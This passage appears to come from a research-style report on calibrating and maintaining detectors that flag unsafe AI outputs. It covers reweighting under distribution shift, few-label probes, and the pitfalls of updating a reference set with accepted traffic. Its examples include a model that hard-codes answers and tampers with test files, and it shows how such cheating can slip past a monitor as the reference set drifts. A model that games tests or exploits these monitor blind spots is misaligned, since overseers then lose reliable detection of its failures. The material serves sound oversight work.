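Suppose 900 of 1,000 references are in Python and 100 are in Rust, and a threshold flags 2% of the safe Python transcripts and 32% of the safe Rust ones. The false-alarm rate is 5% on the reference set, but it rises to 17% if safe traffic is now half Python and half Rust. Giving each Python reference a weight of 0.56 and each Rust reference a weight of 5 reproduces the 17%, and the developer can then raise the threshold until the weighted rate is back at 5%. The estimate becomes less precise because the 100 Rust references carry half of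 the total weight. The 1,000 weighted references give about as much precision as 360 unweighted ones, according to the standard formula (Σw)²/Σw².

Reweighting works only where the reference set and the new traffic overlap. If the new traffic includes Go transcripts and the reference set has none, no reweighting can make the reference set represent them. Having only a few is hardly better, since each would get a very large weight and one odd example could determine the threshold.

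The developer also has to estimate p_new from a pool that contains unsafe outputs. In the pool with 400 cheating transcripts, 39.8% of transcripts edit test files, compared with 3% of the references. Weights calculated from those shares would multiply the influence of the references with honest test edits by 13. Those references would then make up 39.8% of the weighted reference set, and tampering would look normal. The developer can avoid this by calculating the weights from features of the job, such as the programming language, rather than from the model's behaviour. Even then, the weights will be wrong if the model misbehaves more often in some kinds of job than in others.

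### A handful of unsafe labels

None of these remedies shows which differences from the reference set are dangerous, but a few unsafe examples can. In *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) trained classifiers on activations to detect spam and dishonesty, using one to ten examples of the target behaviour. On average, adding many normal examples worked better than using equal numbers of both kinds. Having a language model generate more examples from the few real ones helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones, although generating too many made the results worse. Larger models needed fewer examples.

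Chen and colleagues' calibration results suggest that a few labels could help under benign shift. With about ten unsafe labels, FREQMASK-KM's AUROC rose from a range of 0.27–0.75 to 0.73–0.89. They attribute this to the uncalibrated detector doing so badly on the new domains that even a rough correction improved it. When all the safe traffic is familiar, so few labels can make a detector worse.

Developers can also use labels to evaluate a detector, which may be the safest use of a very small number of them. On Qwen3 8B, FREQMASK-KM had an AUROC of 0.378 with one mask size and 0.915 with another. Ten unsafe responses, compared with a large safe set, would be enough to identify the better mask size, because the standard errors of the two AUROCs would be at most 0.15 and 0.09. The estimated detection rate would still be imprecise. If the detector caught eight of the ten, the 95% confidence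 interval would run from 44% to 97%.

A classifier trained on known failures may miss unfamiliar ones, as Feng and colleagues' guard model often did. A developer can run such a classifier alongside a detector based on the reference set, which has a chance of flagging new kinds of failure. Each detector adds false alarms, so to keep the total the same, the developer needs to set both thresholds to flag fewer outputs.

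### Refreshing the reference set with accepted traffic

Automatically updating the reference set with outputs that the detector has passed saves verification time, but it makes both kinds of error worse.

Suppose the model writes ten programs with hard-coded answers each month, and the detector catches seven of them. The other three enter the reference set, which contains 12 such programs after four months. If the programs resemble one another and the detector uses nearest-neighbour scoring with k = 10, each new one now has at least ten close neighbours in the reference set and will probably pass. The detection rate has then fallen from 70% towards zero, although the model's behaviour hasn't changed.

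Automatic updates don't correct for benign shift either, because safe outputs that the detector flags never enter the reference set. If the detector flags 80% of migrations, only the 20% that look most like the old references are added. Updates can also cause the detector to flag familiar safe outputs. Suppose the developer replaces the whole reference set each month with accepted traffic and resets the threshold to flag 5% of it. Each update removes the most unusual 5% of what was left. If the ranking of outputs stays the same, the detector flags 9.75% of the original safe traffic after one update and 43% after ten.

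A developer can avoid this loop by sampling at random from all recent traffic, including the alarms, and adding only what reviewers have verified. Reviewers will still let through any kind of misbehaviour that they can't recognise, so it also makes sense to keep the original detector running and send them the outputs that it flags but the updated one passes. Many of these outputs will be harmless new work, but they will also include any of the hard-coded programs that the updated detector has started to pass.
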